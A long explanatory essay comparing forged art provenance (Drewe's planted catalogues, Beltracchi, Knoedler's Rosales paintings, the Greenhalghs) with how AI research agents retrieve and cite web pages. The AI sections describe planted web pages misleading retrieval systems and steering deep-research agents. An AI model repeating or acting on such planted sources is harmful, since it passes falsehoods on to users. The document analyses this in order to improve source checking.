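# Forged provenance and the checking of sources cited by AI

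## What provenance and citations are meant to prove

Provenance is the recorded history of where an object or document came from and who has held it. Dealers, museums and auction houses use it to help decide whether a painting is by the artist whose name it carries, so some forgers have forged the records as well as the paintings. Similarly, AI systems that answer questions from the web attach citations that should let a reader check the answer. In both cases, a false record can mislead the checker if it is somewhere the checker will look.

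The fraudster John Drewe forged a 1950s exhibition catalogue and swapped it for the original in the National Art Library in London, a curator recounts in *From Artifice to Artefact* (2016), a post from the V&A, which houses the library. The real catalogue lists one work by Alberto Giacometti and has no pictures. Drewe's version listed three and included a picture of one of them, and he rusted its staples and stained its pages. A reader who asked for the catalogue could have received the forgery. False sources can also be planted on the web. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published an article about the best traffic police at hula-hooping, using officers he had made up. During an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the host typed the subject into Google. The AI Overview, a machine-written summary above the search results,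 brought up Germain's website and described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland who directed traffic with hoops.

Both would have passed an ordinary check, because the catalogue was in the library, the page was on the web, and each contained what someone would cite it for.

### Provenance in the art market

According to the International Foundation for Art Research's *Provenance Guide*, an ideal provenance lists every owner of a work, with dates, how the work changed hands and where it was kept. These records are also relevant to the work's price and legal title. Few works have a complete set. Private owners throw away receipts, small galleries close and their files are lost, and sellers may insist on confidentiality, as the National Gallery of Australia's *How to Read Provenance Information* notes. These innocent gaps help forgers because most genuine pictures have them, so a buyer cannot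 reject every picture with an incomplete history. A forger can also fill a gap by naming a gallery whose files are hard to find.

Exhibition catalogues supply some of the links. A catalogue that illustrates a picture, or gives its title and size, places it in a particular gallery in a particular year. Other links come from dealers' stock books, the ledgers in which a gallery records each work it buys and sells. *Uniting Records from the Knoedler Archives for Provenance Research* (Clements, 2018) examines eleven stock books from the New York gallery Knoedler, which cover 1872 to 1970 and list dates, titles, artists, dimensions and inventory numbers. One portrait by Thomas Gainsborough had reached a San Francisco museum with "J. Horace Harding collection" as its documented origin. The ledgers showed several owners before Harding, going back to 1907, and showed that Harding had returned the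 picture to Knoedler in 1935.

An artist may have made several versions of a picture, so researchers still have to match a ledger or catalogue entry to the right one. Exhibition stickers, gallery labels, collectors' marks and customs stamps on the back of a painting help connect it to these records.

Scholars draw on all of this when they compile a catalogue raisonné, the scholarly list of an artist's accepted works. At the Wildenstein Plattner Institute, which publishes such lists, a committee reviews a dossier on each work and inspects the work itself where possible. According to the institute's *What is a Catalogue Raisonné and Why is it Useful?*, readers should treat the result as an authored publication, and inclusion does not guarantee authenticity. The market has often treated inclusion as a guarantee anyway. In the late twentieth century, auction houses announced that a picture would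 appear in a forthcoming catalogue raisonné to reassure bidders, and people with works to sell put money into the cataloguing projects. Compilers also rely partly on old exhibition catalogues and dealers' records. If a forged exhibition catalogue deceives them, its claims enter the catalogue raisonné, and a later buyer sees two records without knowing that the second is based on the first.

Provenance is one of three kinds of evidence that a painting is authentic. The others are connoisseurship, meaning an expert's judgement of style and handling, and laboratory analysis of the materials. Kallir (2018), in *Art authentication is not an exact science*, compares the three to the legs of a stool, an image borrowed from James Martin, the conservation scientist who exposed the fakes that Knoedler had sold. None is enough on its own, because forgers can make up ownership histories, prominent collectors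 have owned fakes, and the right pigments do not prove who made the painting.

The laboratory is much better at refuting than at confirming. Sloggett, in *Unmasking Art Forgery*, gives the example of an artist who used lead white. Finding lead white in a disputed picture shows little, because thousands of other pictures contain it. Finding titanium white, when the artist worked before anyone manufactured it, may be enough to sink the attribution, unless a later restorer added the paint. Sloggett connects this kind of reasoning to Bayes' rule. Let H be the hypothesis that the artist painted the work, and E the evidence:

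P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

If lead white is common everywhere, P(E) is nearly as large as P(E | H), and the probability of H barely changes. The same reasoning applies to documents. A bill of sale is strong evidence that a painting is authentic only while fakes rarely come with one. Once forgers can produce bills of sale cheaply, P(E) rises and the bill becomes much weaker evidence, however convincing it looks.

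Experts disagree about which kind of evidence should be decisive. Kallir, who compiled the catalogue raisonné of Egon Schiele, thinks connoisseurship binds the other evidence together. Sloggett worries that nobody else can inspect the experience behind a connoisseur's verdict, and that courts have therefore ended up judging the experts instead of the picture. Drewe's fraud suggests that the kinds of evidence also aren't independent, because false paperwork can change a connoisseur's mind. In *Art libraries as a source of false provenance*, Houghton (2003), then head of the library and archive at the Tate gallery in London, mentions a specialist in the painter Ben Nicholson who doubted one of the forgeries but, when shown the paperwork, conceded that the mistake must be his own.

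The paper was convincing partly because of where it was kept. Houghton notes that people generally assume documents in libraries and archives are authentic. This assumption dates back to the ancient world. In *Diplomatics*, an article on the discipline that studies how documents are created and what form they take, Duranti (1989) writes that ancient law commonly treated a document as authentic because a temple, treasury or public office had preserved it. So people began bringing forgeries to the record offices, and by the sixth century the emperor Justinian's civil code contained rules for recognising them.

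### How an AI system finds and cites a page

A language model can write an answer from what it learned in training, without basing any sentence on a particular document. A system with retrieval searches for documents and reads them before it answers. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, describe this process as using two tools. The first sends a query to a search engine and returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a short extract. The second opens an address and returns the text of the page. The system alternates between the tools, determines when to stop, and then writes its answer.

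A research agent is an AI system that searches, reads and writes a cited report over many steps, whereas a simple question-answering system may search only once. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) summarises the usual design as a loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating the plan and synthesising. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI said its own agent would take five to thirty minutes and use hundreds of online sources per report. What an agent reads early on affects what it looks for next. A false page can therefore add a false sentence to the report and also, as Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, steer the rest of the search.

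One design, described in *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), divides the work among several AI agents. Reader agents extract snippets from web pages and tag each one with an identifier in square brackets. An aggregator merges the snippets into short reports, and a writer agent combines those into the final text and turns the tags into a bibliography, so that people can trace each claim "to its provenance". Here, "provenance" means the path from a sentence in the report back to a web page. This is narrower than the word's meaning in an auction house, because it doesn't cover who made the page, when, or on what basis.

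The notation of Yu and colleagues makes the gap easy to see. They write the report r as a function of the user's question q and the pool of pages D that the agent has collected:

r = f(q, D)

They then judge a report on whether the pages the agent read, D, support it, G(r, D), whether it is consistent across sources, C(r, D), and whether it completes the task, U(r, q). The first two measures compare the report with D. If D includes a false page, an agent that repeats it faithfully does well on support, and several pages repeating the same falsehood will not look inconsistent. These are sensible measures of whether an agent used its reading properly, but they don't test whether the pages are true.

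Something therefore has to judge the pages themselves, and Luo and colleagues find that most systems leave this to the model's implicit sense of which sources are authoritative, current and in agreement. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that its agent "may struggle with distinguishing authoritative information from rumors". Since February 2026, users have been able to restrict its searches to sites they trust, which should keep out pages like Germain's. This would help less against a forgery inside a collection that anyone would have trusted, such as the National Art Library's.

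Readers could follow the links and check the sources themselves. But Germain told Scientific American that people click on these links less than they used to click on search results, and that the linked page sometimes lacks the information. Long reports are also harder to check, because one bad conclusion may appear among dozens of good citations.

### Four questions to ask of a source

Whether the source is a bill of sale or a web page, checking it involves four separate questions:

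1. Does it exist? An existence check tests whether anyone can find the cited source at all.
2. Is it what it purports to be? An authenticity check tests whether the stated person made it at the stated time.
3. Does it contain what the citation attributes to it? A support check compares the claim with the text.
4. Is it independent of the other sources? Sources are independent when one author, one forger or copying cannot explain their agreement.

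Much of the public concern about AI citations has been about whether the cited work exists. An invented reference cites a work that does not, and a language model usually produces one by mistake, combining a plausible author, title and journal. Luo and colleagues therefore place invented references at the bottom of their scale of threats, the level with no adversary, and put people who publish or edit pages to mislead an agent on the levels above. A planted source is a false document that someone has placed where a checker will find it and take it for genuine. Looking up a reference immediately exposes an invented one, but it doesn't expose a planted source and may even reassure the checker, because the link leads to a real page.

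An authentic document can also contain false information, and a forged one can contain true information. Duranti's example of an honest error is a birth certificate that a registry issues properly but with the wrong date of birth. In the Middle Ages, fire or war often destroyed the charters that proved people's rights. Some owners forged replacements that contained the same true information but had counterfeit signatures and seals.

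| Source | Exists? | Is what it purports to be? | Supports the claim? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | No | – | – | Unknown |
| Real page, cited for something absent from it | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Birth certificate with the wrong date | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replacement for a burnt charter | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drewe's catalogue | Yes | No | Yes | No |
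| Germain's hula-hoop page | Yes | Yes, as to author and date | Yes | No |

The last two rows are both planted sources, but the archivist's method of establishing who made a document and when would have exposed only one of them. Drewe's booklet was made to look like the work of a real gallery in the 1950s, so finding its actual author and date would have exposed it. Germain published his page under his own name on his own site, so confirming that he wrote it would not have shown that the police officers in it were imaginary. For a page like this, it is more useful to ask how the author could know, and whether anyone else in a position to know agrees.

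Agreement between documents is much stronger evidence when they are independent, but independence is easy to misjudge. Suppose one in ten documents of a certain type is false. If two of them record the same sale and their faults are unrelated, the chance that both are false is one in a hundred. If one person made both, the chance is still one in ten, however many more documents that person adds. Drewe produced letters and bills of sale as well as catalogues, so a buyer who compared them would have found that they agreed. Honest copying also makes documents less independent, as when a catalogue raisonné repeats an entry from an exhibition catalogue. On the web, one person can publish at any number of addresses, so the number of pages that agree doesn't show how many people produced them.

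## False papers supplied with the artwork

A seller can supply a false history with the artwork, without using an archive. Wolfgang and Helene Beltracchi did so in Germany, the dealer Glafira Rosales in New York, and the Greenhalgh family in Bolton, in the north of England. Major auction houses, the customers of one of New York's oldest galleries, and the British Museum accepted these false histories.

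### The Beltracchis' inherited collection

Wolfgang Beltracchi painted pictures in the styles of early twentieth-century artists such as Max Ernst, Heinrich Campendonk and André Derain. His wife Helene and her sister Jeanette told buyers that they had inherited the pictures from their grandfather, Werner Jägers. According to Meinhof's *Blut ist dicker als Wasser*, they said Jägers was an industrialist who had bought the works from Alfred Flechtheim and hidden them during the war in the Eifel, a hilly region of western Germany. Flechtheim was a renowned dealer in the 1920s and could plausibly have sold such pictures. The group said other forgeries came from a second collection, that of Wilhelm Knops.

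Jägers was a real person, although accounts of the case disagree about this. Meinhof and the Belgian broadcaster BRF both identify him as a Cologne businessman who died in 1992, and *Four to go on trial in German “Werner Jäger” forgery case* (Gerlis, 2011) describes him as the sisters' grandfather. But he never collected art. *True scale of alleged Beltracchi forgeries revealed* (Michalska, Burns and Rivetti, 2011) calls both collections fictitious, which can be misread as meaning that he was fictitious too. The group attached an invented collection to a real relative, which made the story harder to fault. A buyer who looked Jägers up would have found a businessman from the right city, whose granddaughters were in fact selling the pictures. Nobody could ask him about them, because he died before the sales that prosecutors investigated began in the mid-1990s.

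The forgers also made labels reading "Sammlung Flechtheim" (Flechtheim collection) for the backs of the paintings. Flechtheim had never used such labels, but a buyer who saw one might feel the research had already been done. In 2007 Christie's sold a supposed Derain, *Bateaux à Collioure*, for £2 million. Its catalogue gave the Knops collection as the provenance and included a photograph of one of the forged labels, which researchers could then find in a genuine source.

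The Beltracchis also staged a family photograph. Helene posed as her own grandmother, with some of the forgeries on the wall behind her, so that the print would pass for an old picture of the collection at home.

These props supported a history that the market already wanted to hear. According to the study *Die Fälschungen Wolfgang Beltracchis in der Postmoderne*, the two collections made the pictures look like fresh discoveries and prevented suspicion that the Nazis had looted them. Buyers of German modernist art have reason to worry about looting, because a victim's heirs may have a claim to the picture. Beltracchi also understood how much the trade valued experts' written opinions, and he provided those too. The Ernst specialist Werner Spies authenticated *Tremblement de Terre*, which Sotheby's sold for $1.1 million in 2009.

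In 2006 the Cologne auction house Lempertz sold *Red Picture with Horses* as a Campendonk. Some accounts put the price at €2.8 million. The legal blog Dispute Resolution Germany puts it at about €2.9 million and reports that a Cologne court later held Lempertz liable to the buyer for that amount. Lempertz auctioned five works in all from the supposed Jägers collection.

After its first sale, a forgery began to acquire a real provenance. The actor Steve Martin bought another forged Campendonk, *Landschaft mit Pferden*, in 2004, and Christie's resold it for £344,000 in 2006. Anyone who checked Martin's ownership would have confirmed it. Only the earliest owners listed were false, and each honest resale added a real owner between them and the next buyer.

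In October 2011 a Cologne court convicted Wolfgang and Helene Beltracchi, Jeanette, and their partner Otto Schulte-Kellinghaus over 14 works. After a plea bargain, Wolfgang received six years and Helene four. The total number of forgeries is much larger. The police had listed 53 works by then, many of them sold too long ago to prosecute. In *Beltracchi admits to faking the work of an estimated 50 artists*, Michalska (2012) reports Wolfgang's later estimate of how many painters he had imitated.

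### Knoedler and the collector without a name

Rosales had no labels, photographs or bills of sale for most of her paintings, only a story about a man whom she and the staff of the Knoedler gallery called "Mr X".

The fullest account comes from the federal judge Paul Gardephe (2015), who ruled in *De Sole et al v. Knoedler Gallery, LLC et al* on whether two buyers' lawsuits could go to trial. He writes that Knoedler sold 32 Rosales paintings between 1994 and 2008, all of them forgeries. Newspapers have often used larger figures. The familiar total of more than 60 works and $80 million, as in *Art Dealer Pleads Guilty In Manhattan Federal Court*, a press release from the US Attorney's Office, covers two galleries. According to the indictment, in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Glafira Rosales* (2015), Rosales sold about 40 works to a gallery whose description fits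 Knoedler, and another 23 went to a second gallery. The first gallery paid more than $20.7 million for its works and took more than $63.7 million from its customers.

The individual sales in Gardephe's ruling show how the difference between what Knoedler paid and what it charged grew:

| Supposed artist | Year of sale | Knoedler paid Rosales | Customer paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Diebenkorn | 1994 | $50,000 | $95,000 |
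| Franz Kline | 1997 | $300,000 | $535,000 |
| Mark Rothko | 1999 | $155,000 | $615,000 |
| Jackson Pollock | 2001 | $750,000 | $2 million (later refunded) |
| Mark Rothko | 2004 | $950,000 | $8.3 million |
| Jackson Pollock | 2007 | $950,000 | $15.3 million |

According to Rosales, Mr X and his wife were Jewish émigrés from Europe who had settled in Mexico. He travelled to the United States on business from the late 1940s and bought paintings directly from the artists. The couple died in the early 1990s and their children inherited the collection. The son, who lived in Mexico City and Zurich, was selling it gradually and wanted to remain anonymous.

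Nearly every detail of this story explains why a document was missing. If Mr X bought directly from the artists, no dealer's stock book would record the sale. Rosales said that he had paid in cash, so there would be no cheques, and that the family had disposed of his correspondence with the artists after he died. The son's wish for privacy meant that nobody at Knoedler could question him. Rosales changed parts of the story over the years, particularly the name of the adviser who had introduced Mr X to the painters, but she never had to produce a document that someone could test.

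The collection could also grow to meet demand. In June 1998 Ann Freedman, Knoedler's president, asked whether it included a Pollock. By early August Rosales had said it did.

Rosales provided forged papers for about 13 of the works she sold to the two galleries. She said these works came from a Spanish collector, and in the papers he "certified" that he had got them from a gallery in Spain. Her undocumented story about Mr X worked at least as well. A forged certificate gives an investigator a signature, a date and a named gallery to check, and the Mr X story provided none of these.

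Knoedler gave customers a more orderly account than the one Rosales had given the gallery. Its invoice for the $8.3 million Rothko that Domenico and Eleanore De Sole bought in 2004 listed three entries under provenance: the artist, a private collection in Switzerland, and descent to the present owner. An honest invoice for a picture from a discreet family might look the same. Under "Literature", Knoedler promised that the work would appear in a forthcoming supplement to the Rothko catalogue raisonné, so the buyers were given a publication to rely on that did not yet exist.

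Domenico De Sole asked Freedman, the seller, to put everything she had told the couple in writing, and later testified that he would not have paid without the letter. Her letter named eleven specialists who had "viewed" the painting. Eleanore De Sole took this to mean that they had judged it genuine, but nearly all of them later testified that they do not authenticate works of art.

Museums and scholars lent the paintings credibility in a similar way. The Fondation Beyeler, a Swiss museum, exhibited a supposed Barnett Newman from Rosales. David Anfam, who wrote the Rothko catalogue raisonné, remarked that it would be surprising if the museum had shown the picture while doubting it. Freedman cited Anfam to the De Soles. Each endorsement was partly a reason for the next, and none added information about where the paintings had been before Rosales brought them in. Gardephe observes that, without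 documents, Knoedler used the exhibition history, the list of viewers and its own endorsement to sell the paintings.

That endorsement was very valuable. Michael Knoedler had founded the gallery in 1846, and researchers use its old ledgers, among other records, to verify other people's provenances. Freedman and Knoedler argued in their defense against the lawsuits that experienced collectors should have investigated for themselves. Gardephe thought a jury could reasonably disagree, partly because of the gallery's reputation and partly because the truth was so hard to find. He also left it to a jury to decide whether Freedman had known that the paintings were fake. Rosales pleaded guilty, but Freedman maintained that she had believed the paintings were genuine and pointed out that she had bought some herself.

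### The Greenhalghs and genuine old records

Shaun Greenhalgh forged objects and his parents, George and Olive, sold them, often using a genuine old record of a similar, now lost object.

Their best-known forgery was the Amarna Princess, a headless alabaster figure 52 centimetres high. It was supposed to date from the fourteenth century BC and show a daughter of the pharaoh Akhenaten. According to the family, the owner's great-grandfather had bought it in 1892 at the auction of the contents of Silverton Park, the Devon seat of the fourth Earl of Egremont. The auction was real and its catalogue survives. In *How the entire British art world was duped by a fake Egyptian statue*, Bailey (2006) found three lots that might have included the figure, all described too vaguely to identify any object: "a draped figure of a female", five marble statuettes, and eight Egyptian figures.

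Old sale catalogues suit this method because, as Flynn (2007) notes in *Faking it*, many had no illustrations and only scant descriptions. Almost any Egyptian figure could plausibly belong to a lot of eight unspecified Egyptian figures. A researcher who checked the catalogue would find that it existed, had the right date and didn't contradict the story, and could easily mistake this for confirmation.

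Admirers of the statue came up with their own explanation for the gap. In a report posted in December 2004, the Ancient Egypt and Archaeology Web Site acknowledged that the catalogue had no recognisable description of the piece. It suggested that an earlier member of the earl's family might have acquired the statue in Rome, and that people at the time might have mistaken it for a classical draped figure. The guess was reasonable, since the sale had included Egyptian mummy cases, but it treated the weakest point of the provenance as an interesting historical problem.

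Bolton Museum bought the statue in 2003 for £440,000. The main funder was the National Heritage Memorial Fund. Its announcement, *Queen Nerfititi’s daughter seen for first time thanks to NHMF grant* (2003), records a grant of £360,767 and states as fact that the statue had been in private ownership in the North West for more than a century. It also describes a "race against time" to raise the money before a public auction, which was a bad time to re-examine what the 1892 auction lot had contained.

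The organisations that accepted the statue relied largely on the same few opinions. Curators at the British Museum examined the figure informally and raised no doubts. When the fund asked the museum for advice, the curator Jeffery Spencer accepted both the style and the provenance supplied. A second funder, the National Art Collections Fund, also relied on the British Museum's expertise. Christie's handled the sale, the tax authorities approved a concession, and a London gallery exhibited the statue. None of these organisations added a record of where it had been before the Greenhalghs offered it.

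The family passed off *The Faun*, a stoneware sculpture, as a Paul Gauguin by combining genuine records with a forged one. Gauguin had drawn a faun sculpture in a sketchbook, and a Paris gallery, Nunès et Fiquet, had listed a "Faun" in a 1917 exhibition. Two scholarly books from the 1960s mention both, so anyone with access to a good library could learn that the sculpture had existed and was missing. Shaun Greenhalgh made a sculpture to match. Olive, using her maiden name, Roscoe, gave Sotheby's a copy of a supposed bill from the gallery for the sculpture's sale to Roderick O'Conor, a painter and friend of Gauguin. The Art Newspaper's *Art Institute of Chicago Gauguin sculpture is fake* doubts that Sotheby's ever asked how she was related to O'Conor.

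Sotheby's sold the piece in 1994, with a note that the forthcoming Gauguin catalogue raisonné would include it, and the Art Institute of Chicago bought it from a dealer three years later. The museum did its own research first. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Taken in by a complete fake*, its scholars discovered a faun ceramic in the listing of a Gauguin exhibition of 1906. This was independent evidence that no forger had supplied, and it was still no help. Let E be the discovery of the listing. In the odds form of Bayes' rule:

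P(genuine | E) / P(fake | E) = [P(E | genuine) / P(E | fake)] × [P(genuine) / P(fake)]

The 1906 listing of Gauguin's lost faun would exist whether the museum was looking at the original or a copy made to replace it. The first ratio on the right is therefore close to one, and the listing should barely have changed the odds. It showed that Gauguin had made a faun, but the only evidence that this was the same faun was the family's bill. The museum's statement, carried in Artdaily's *Art Institute of Chicago Issues Statement Regarding The Faun* (2007), describes the ownership papers as counterfeit.

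### Why the checkers stopped

Each of these histories led back to someone nobody could question. Werner Jägers was dead, Mr X was dead and his son was unnamed, and the only evidence that the great-grandfather had gone to the Silverton Park auction was his descendants' word. Genuine provenances have such gaps too, so the checker could stop there without feeling they had skipped anything.

Buyers also treated evidence that nobody else had a right to an object as evidence that it was genuine. The Jägers story addressed the fear of Nazi loot. Bailey writes that there was relief at Bolton that the statue seemed to have been in Britain for over a century, since that meant nobody had recently taken it out of Egypt illegally. People are less inclined to question a history that settles such a worry. But such a history isn't evidence of authenticity, because a new forgery has no earlier owner from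 whom it could have been stolen.

The sellers also gave buyers different reasons to stop checking. Beltracchi's buyers had a label to look at, Knoedler's had been told why there was nothing to find, and the Greenhalghs' could look up a genuine old record. Anyone who went on to search the papers of Flechtheim, the American painters or the Earl of Egremont would still have found no trace of the object, and might have held that against the seller. John Drewe guarded against this by putting false records in the archives where such a person would look.

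## False documents planted in archives

In 1986 John Drewe, who had no training in art history, saw an advertisement in the magazine Private Eye in which John Myatt, a struggling artist, offered to paint "genuine fakes". Over the next decade Myatt imitated Ben Nicholson, Alberto Giacometti, Graham Sutherland and others, usually for about £250 a picture, and Drewe sold the results. Buncombe (1999), in *Art fraud of the century fooled Tate*, writes that Myatt aged the paintings with a mixture of household emulsion, lubricating jelly and the contents of a vacuum cleaner. Drewe produced the provenance documents himself. Several dealers thought the paintings were poor but bought them because of these documents, according to The Seattle Times' *Art Scam Fooled Experts For Years* (1999).

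### From a photocopy to a planted catalogue

Houghton, who ran the Tate's library and archive while Drewe was using them, describes how Drewe forged documents. Drewe first asked an archive for a photocopy of a genuine gallery document from the right years, which any registered reader could do. He cut out the letterhead, pasted it onto a new sheet, and used an old typewriter to add a record of the sale of a painting that Myatt had only just finished. He could also paste in the stamp that the archive puts on its photocopies. Then he photocopied the whole sheet, which hid the joins.

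The buyer received what looked like a copy of a 1950s bill of sale, on a real gallery's paper, with a stamp naming the national collection that supposedly held the original. Sometimes Drewe had a rubber stamp made to add the mark in fresh ink. There was no original, but a photocopy didn't look suspicious because an honest researcher would also have left the archive with one.

A careful buyer could still ask the archive for the original, and Houghton notes that people who did this had their suspicions confirmed. Drewe's more ambitious forgeries removed this safeguard, because a buyer who checked would now find an original that matched. He photographed Myatt's paintings and put the photographs, with invented details of sales, into galleries' own records. He also took real exhibition catalogues off library shelves and left altered versions in their place.

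Houghton lists the damage known by 2003. Someone had inserted a photograph of a forged Giacometti into the Tate Archive's album of works that the Hanover Gallery handled in the 1950s. Forgeries had replaced at least two catalogues in the Tate Library and at least one in the National Art Library. Bailey (1999), in *'The biggest contemporary art fraud of the century'*, adds that Drewe put photographs into the Tate's records of a second gallery, the O'Hana, and interfered with the archive of the Institute of Contemporary Arts (ICA) in London.

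Auction houses passed these references on to their customers. When Phillips sold a supposed Nicholson gouache, *Cockerel*, for £4,234 in June 1993, its catalogue said that the Tate's records of the Hanover Gallery included the work. The Art Newspaper's *The Modernist fakes mountain* (1999) quotes the entry. A bidder who saw this citation might have felt no need to visit the archive.

Drewe also made separate institutions look like independent sources for the same false history. Christie's sold one of the fake Sutherlands, a *Crucifixion*, in November 1993. According to its listed history, Sutherland had given it to a Catholic order, the Servites, in 1956, and the ICA had exhibited it in 1967. Drewe had tricked the Servites into supplying a false provenance and had inserted information into the ICA's records.

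The *Crucifixion* sold for only £1,437, and many of the other fakes went for a few thousand pounds. The low prices probably protected Drewe. A gallery owner told Buncombe that nobody bothered to check the history of a painting worth less than £100,000.

### Access and the £20,000 gift

Drewe needed to handle the records, so he presented himself as a serious researcher and a benefactor. To get into the V&A's archives, he wrote himself a character reference under a false name. According to The Seattle Times, the ICA gave him the key to its records after he donated two paintings, both now known to be fakes. They may be the Le Corbusier and the Giacometti that Sotheby's sold for £9,500 each at an ICA auction in February 1990, since both are on The Art Newspaper's list of suspect works.

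Drewe tried the same approach at the Tate, and there are two accounts of why it failed. Houghton recalls that Drewe offered two paintings in the style of Roger Bissière and that the Tate declined them because they weren't good enough, before anyone had become suspicious. *Exploitation of the Tate Archives* (Bailey, 1998) reports a different account, given at Drewe's trial by Sarah Fox-Pitt, the curator responsible for archive acquisitions. She said the Tate had been interested in a Bissière and had asked the artist's family about it, and that their answers raised doubts about its authenticity. Fox-Pitt's account is probably the better one, since she was giving evidence about gifts to her own department. If so, the Tate had a warning about Drewe's pictures before it took his money, though not proof that he was dishonest, because a collector can own a fake without knowing it.

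Drewe then gave £20,000 towards cataloguing the Tate's Clark collection. The gallery wrote that his generosity had "bowled over" its staff, and Fox-Pitt testified that they thought a second gift of similar size might follow. The trustees thanked him by name in the annual report for 1992–94.

Accounts also differ on what the money bought. Buncombe writes that it made Drewe a Fellow of the Tate and gave him access to the records. Houghton describes him as a registered user of the archive who also employed others to do research there. She suspects that he wanted special status and hoped the Tate would catalogue useful papers sooner so that he could see them. Ordinary readers could already request gallery records, so the gift may have mattered most for the goodwill it bought. Houghton advises other libraries to give donors no special access, though she admits that this could be diplomatically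 difficult.

The Tate's reading room held at most five researchers, with a member of staff sitting a few feet away. In 2003, Houghton was still baffled that anyone had managed to insert a photograph and sale details into a bound album there. The archivist, Jennifer Booth, had offered a partial explanation in court. Drewe had used the Hanover and O'Hana records extensively in 1991, and Booth accepted that a reader might have taken a page away while staff were briefly out of the room and returned it on another visit, which would have let a forger do the slow work at home. When the court asked whether anyone had ever been caught removing papers, Booth said that a former director of the Tate had removed some and later returned them.

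### The Giacometti "Standing nude"

According to the V&A's *Forged exhibition catalogue produced by John Drewe*, the museum's record of the object, Drewe removed a catalogue from a volume of O'Hana Gallery exhibition catalogues in the National Art Library and substituted a forgery made around 1993. The original was for a show of paintings, sculpture and stage designs "by members of the entertainment world". The forged title changed this to "with contributions from members of the entertainment world", which was perhaps useful because a show with contributions from entertainers could also include a Giacometti. The forgery also moved the opening date from 15 April to 14 April, for no obvious reason.

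The forged catalogue contained a picture of one of Myatt's paintings, *Standing nude*. The Art Newspaper reports that the American buyer Armand Bartos paid $175,000 for the painting through Dominic Taglialatella of Avanti Galleries in New York. Drewe then got the owner to contact Art Research Associates, a firm Drewe had invented, which authenticated the painting for a fee. The Giacometti Association in Paris later declared the painting a fake, and French police seized it in April 1996.

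Bailey's 1998 report of the prosecution's opening speech gives the same price, $175,000, for a fake Nicholson sold in the United States. That price is much more likely to be the Giacometti's. The Art Newspaper's account, published after the trial, names the painting, the buyer and the dealer, whereas Bailey's report gives none of these for the supposed Nicholson. The only Nicholson in the newspaper's list of New York auction sales is *Mexican*, which Sotheby's sold in November 1994 for $57,500. The list doesn't cover private sales, so there could have been another expensive Nicholson, but two fakes selling at exactly the same price would be quite a coincidence. The Independent's report of the opening speech, *Forger 'fooled art galleries for 10 years'*, mentions a fake that sold for roughly the same sum, more than £100,000, but doesn't name the artist. Bailey or the prosecutor probably mixed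 up two of the painters Myatt imitated.

### How many fakes there were

In February 1999 a London judge sentenced Drewe to six years in prison and Myatt, who had testified against him, to one. The charges concerned only nine paintings. Estimates of the full number vary:

| Account | Total | Found | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Seattle Times, February 1999 | About 200 (sum of the next two figures) | 60 | About 140 |
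| Bailey, March 1999 | 200 sold | 60 | The remainder |
| The Art Newspaper, October 1999 | At least 170 (sum of the next two figures) | Over 60 | At least 110 |
| V&A, 2016 | Over 200 commissioned | About 70 | Not given |

The counts differ partly because the V&A counts paintings that Drewe commissioned, while Bailey counts paintings sold. A few more fakes may also have turned up between 1999 and 2016. The number found, 60 to 70, is fairly certain, but the total is an estimate, and Drewe and Myatt have never confirmed how many they sold. Even a full list of Myatt's work might not settle the total. He told police that he hadn't painted some of the fake Nicholsons, which led them to believe that Drewe had used a second artist.

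The Art Newspaper did its own search and found 30 suspect works that major auction houses had sold and more than a dozen that they had withdrawn or failed to sell. It thought most were probably fakes but noted that nobody had yet examined each one. Police estimates of Drewe's proceeds ranged from £1 million to £2 million.

The figures for planted documents are even less certain, because Houghton could count only what the libraries had noticed. Jonathan Searle, one of the detectives, thought that anything Drewe had touched was now suspect, which would include genuine records. For example, the Hanover Gallery album is now weaker evidence for a real Giacometti in it than it was before Drewe opened it.

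### Forged wartime papers in the National Archives

The best-known British case after Drewe's involved history books. The National Archives at Kew, in south-west London, hold the British government's records. Their catalogue entry *Investigation into Forged Documents discovered amongst Authentic Public Records* describes an inquiry in 2005 and 2006 that identified 29 forged documents, all cited in three books by the writer Martin Allen.

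*Hidden Agenda* (2000) claimed that the Duke of Windsor, the former King Edward VIII, had leaked secrets that helped Germany conquer France. According to Lewis's *Writer based books on forged national archive files*, the claim relied on five forgeries, including a supposed letter from the duke to Hitler. *The Hitler/Hess Deception* (2003) described British intelligence deceiving senior Nazis with false peace negotiations. *Himmler's Secret War* (2005) alleged that British agents had murdered Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, on Churchill's orders. Himmler in fact poisoned himself after British forces captured him. One forged letter, in the name of the Foreign Office official John Wheeler-Bennett, proposed to "eliminate" Himmler as soon as he was caught.

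Press reports put the 29 documents in 12 files, while the archives' catalogue lists 14. The figures are compatible because laboratory tests confirmed forgeries in 12 of the 14 files. The other two held six documents that the archives did not test but judged false from their formatting, dating and style. These six seem to be additional to the 29, which the catalogue describes as tested.

Lewis reports that someone planted the papers between 2000 and 2005. The first must have been in place by 2000, when *Hidden Agenda* came out. Ben Fenton, the journalist who investigated the case, writes in an article excerpted in History News Network's *Martin Allen* that one of the archives' experts told police the files had little or no connection to what was in the forgeries. Drewe, by contrast, had put his Giacometti in the album of a gallery that had handled Giacomettis. The forger may have chosen the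 files at Kew because few historians of the subject had read them. A new letter in a well-known file on Himmler would have surprised anyone who knew its contents.

Allen denied forging the documents. "I think I have been set up," he said in 2005, adding that he didn't know who was responsible (*Himmler assassination documents faked*, Taipei Times, 2005). Lewis reports that Allen was believed to be the only person who had ordered all the affected files. Allen told police that he read every file that might touch on his subjects, so he was bound to be the one who came across the papers. In the American edition of the Himmler book, he also suggested that someone had removed genuine documents after he saw them and substituted exact but clumsy replicas to discredit him.

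Mistakes in the papers' wording count against the theory that they are replicas of genuine documents. These mistakes are separate from physical faults such as the laser-printed letterheads. In one letter, dated October 1943, the diplomat Victor Mallet calls himself ambassador to Sweden, a rank he did not hold. If the letter were an exact replica, the original would have contained the same mistake and been suspect too. Genuine versions therefore probably never existed, though this doesn't identify the forger.

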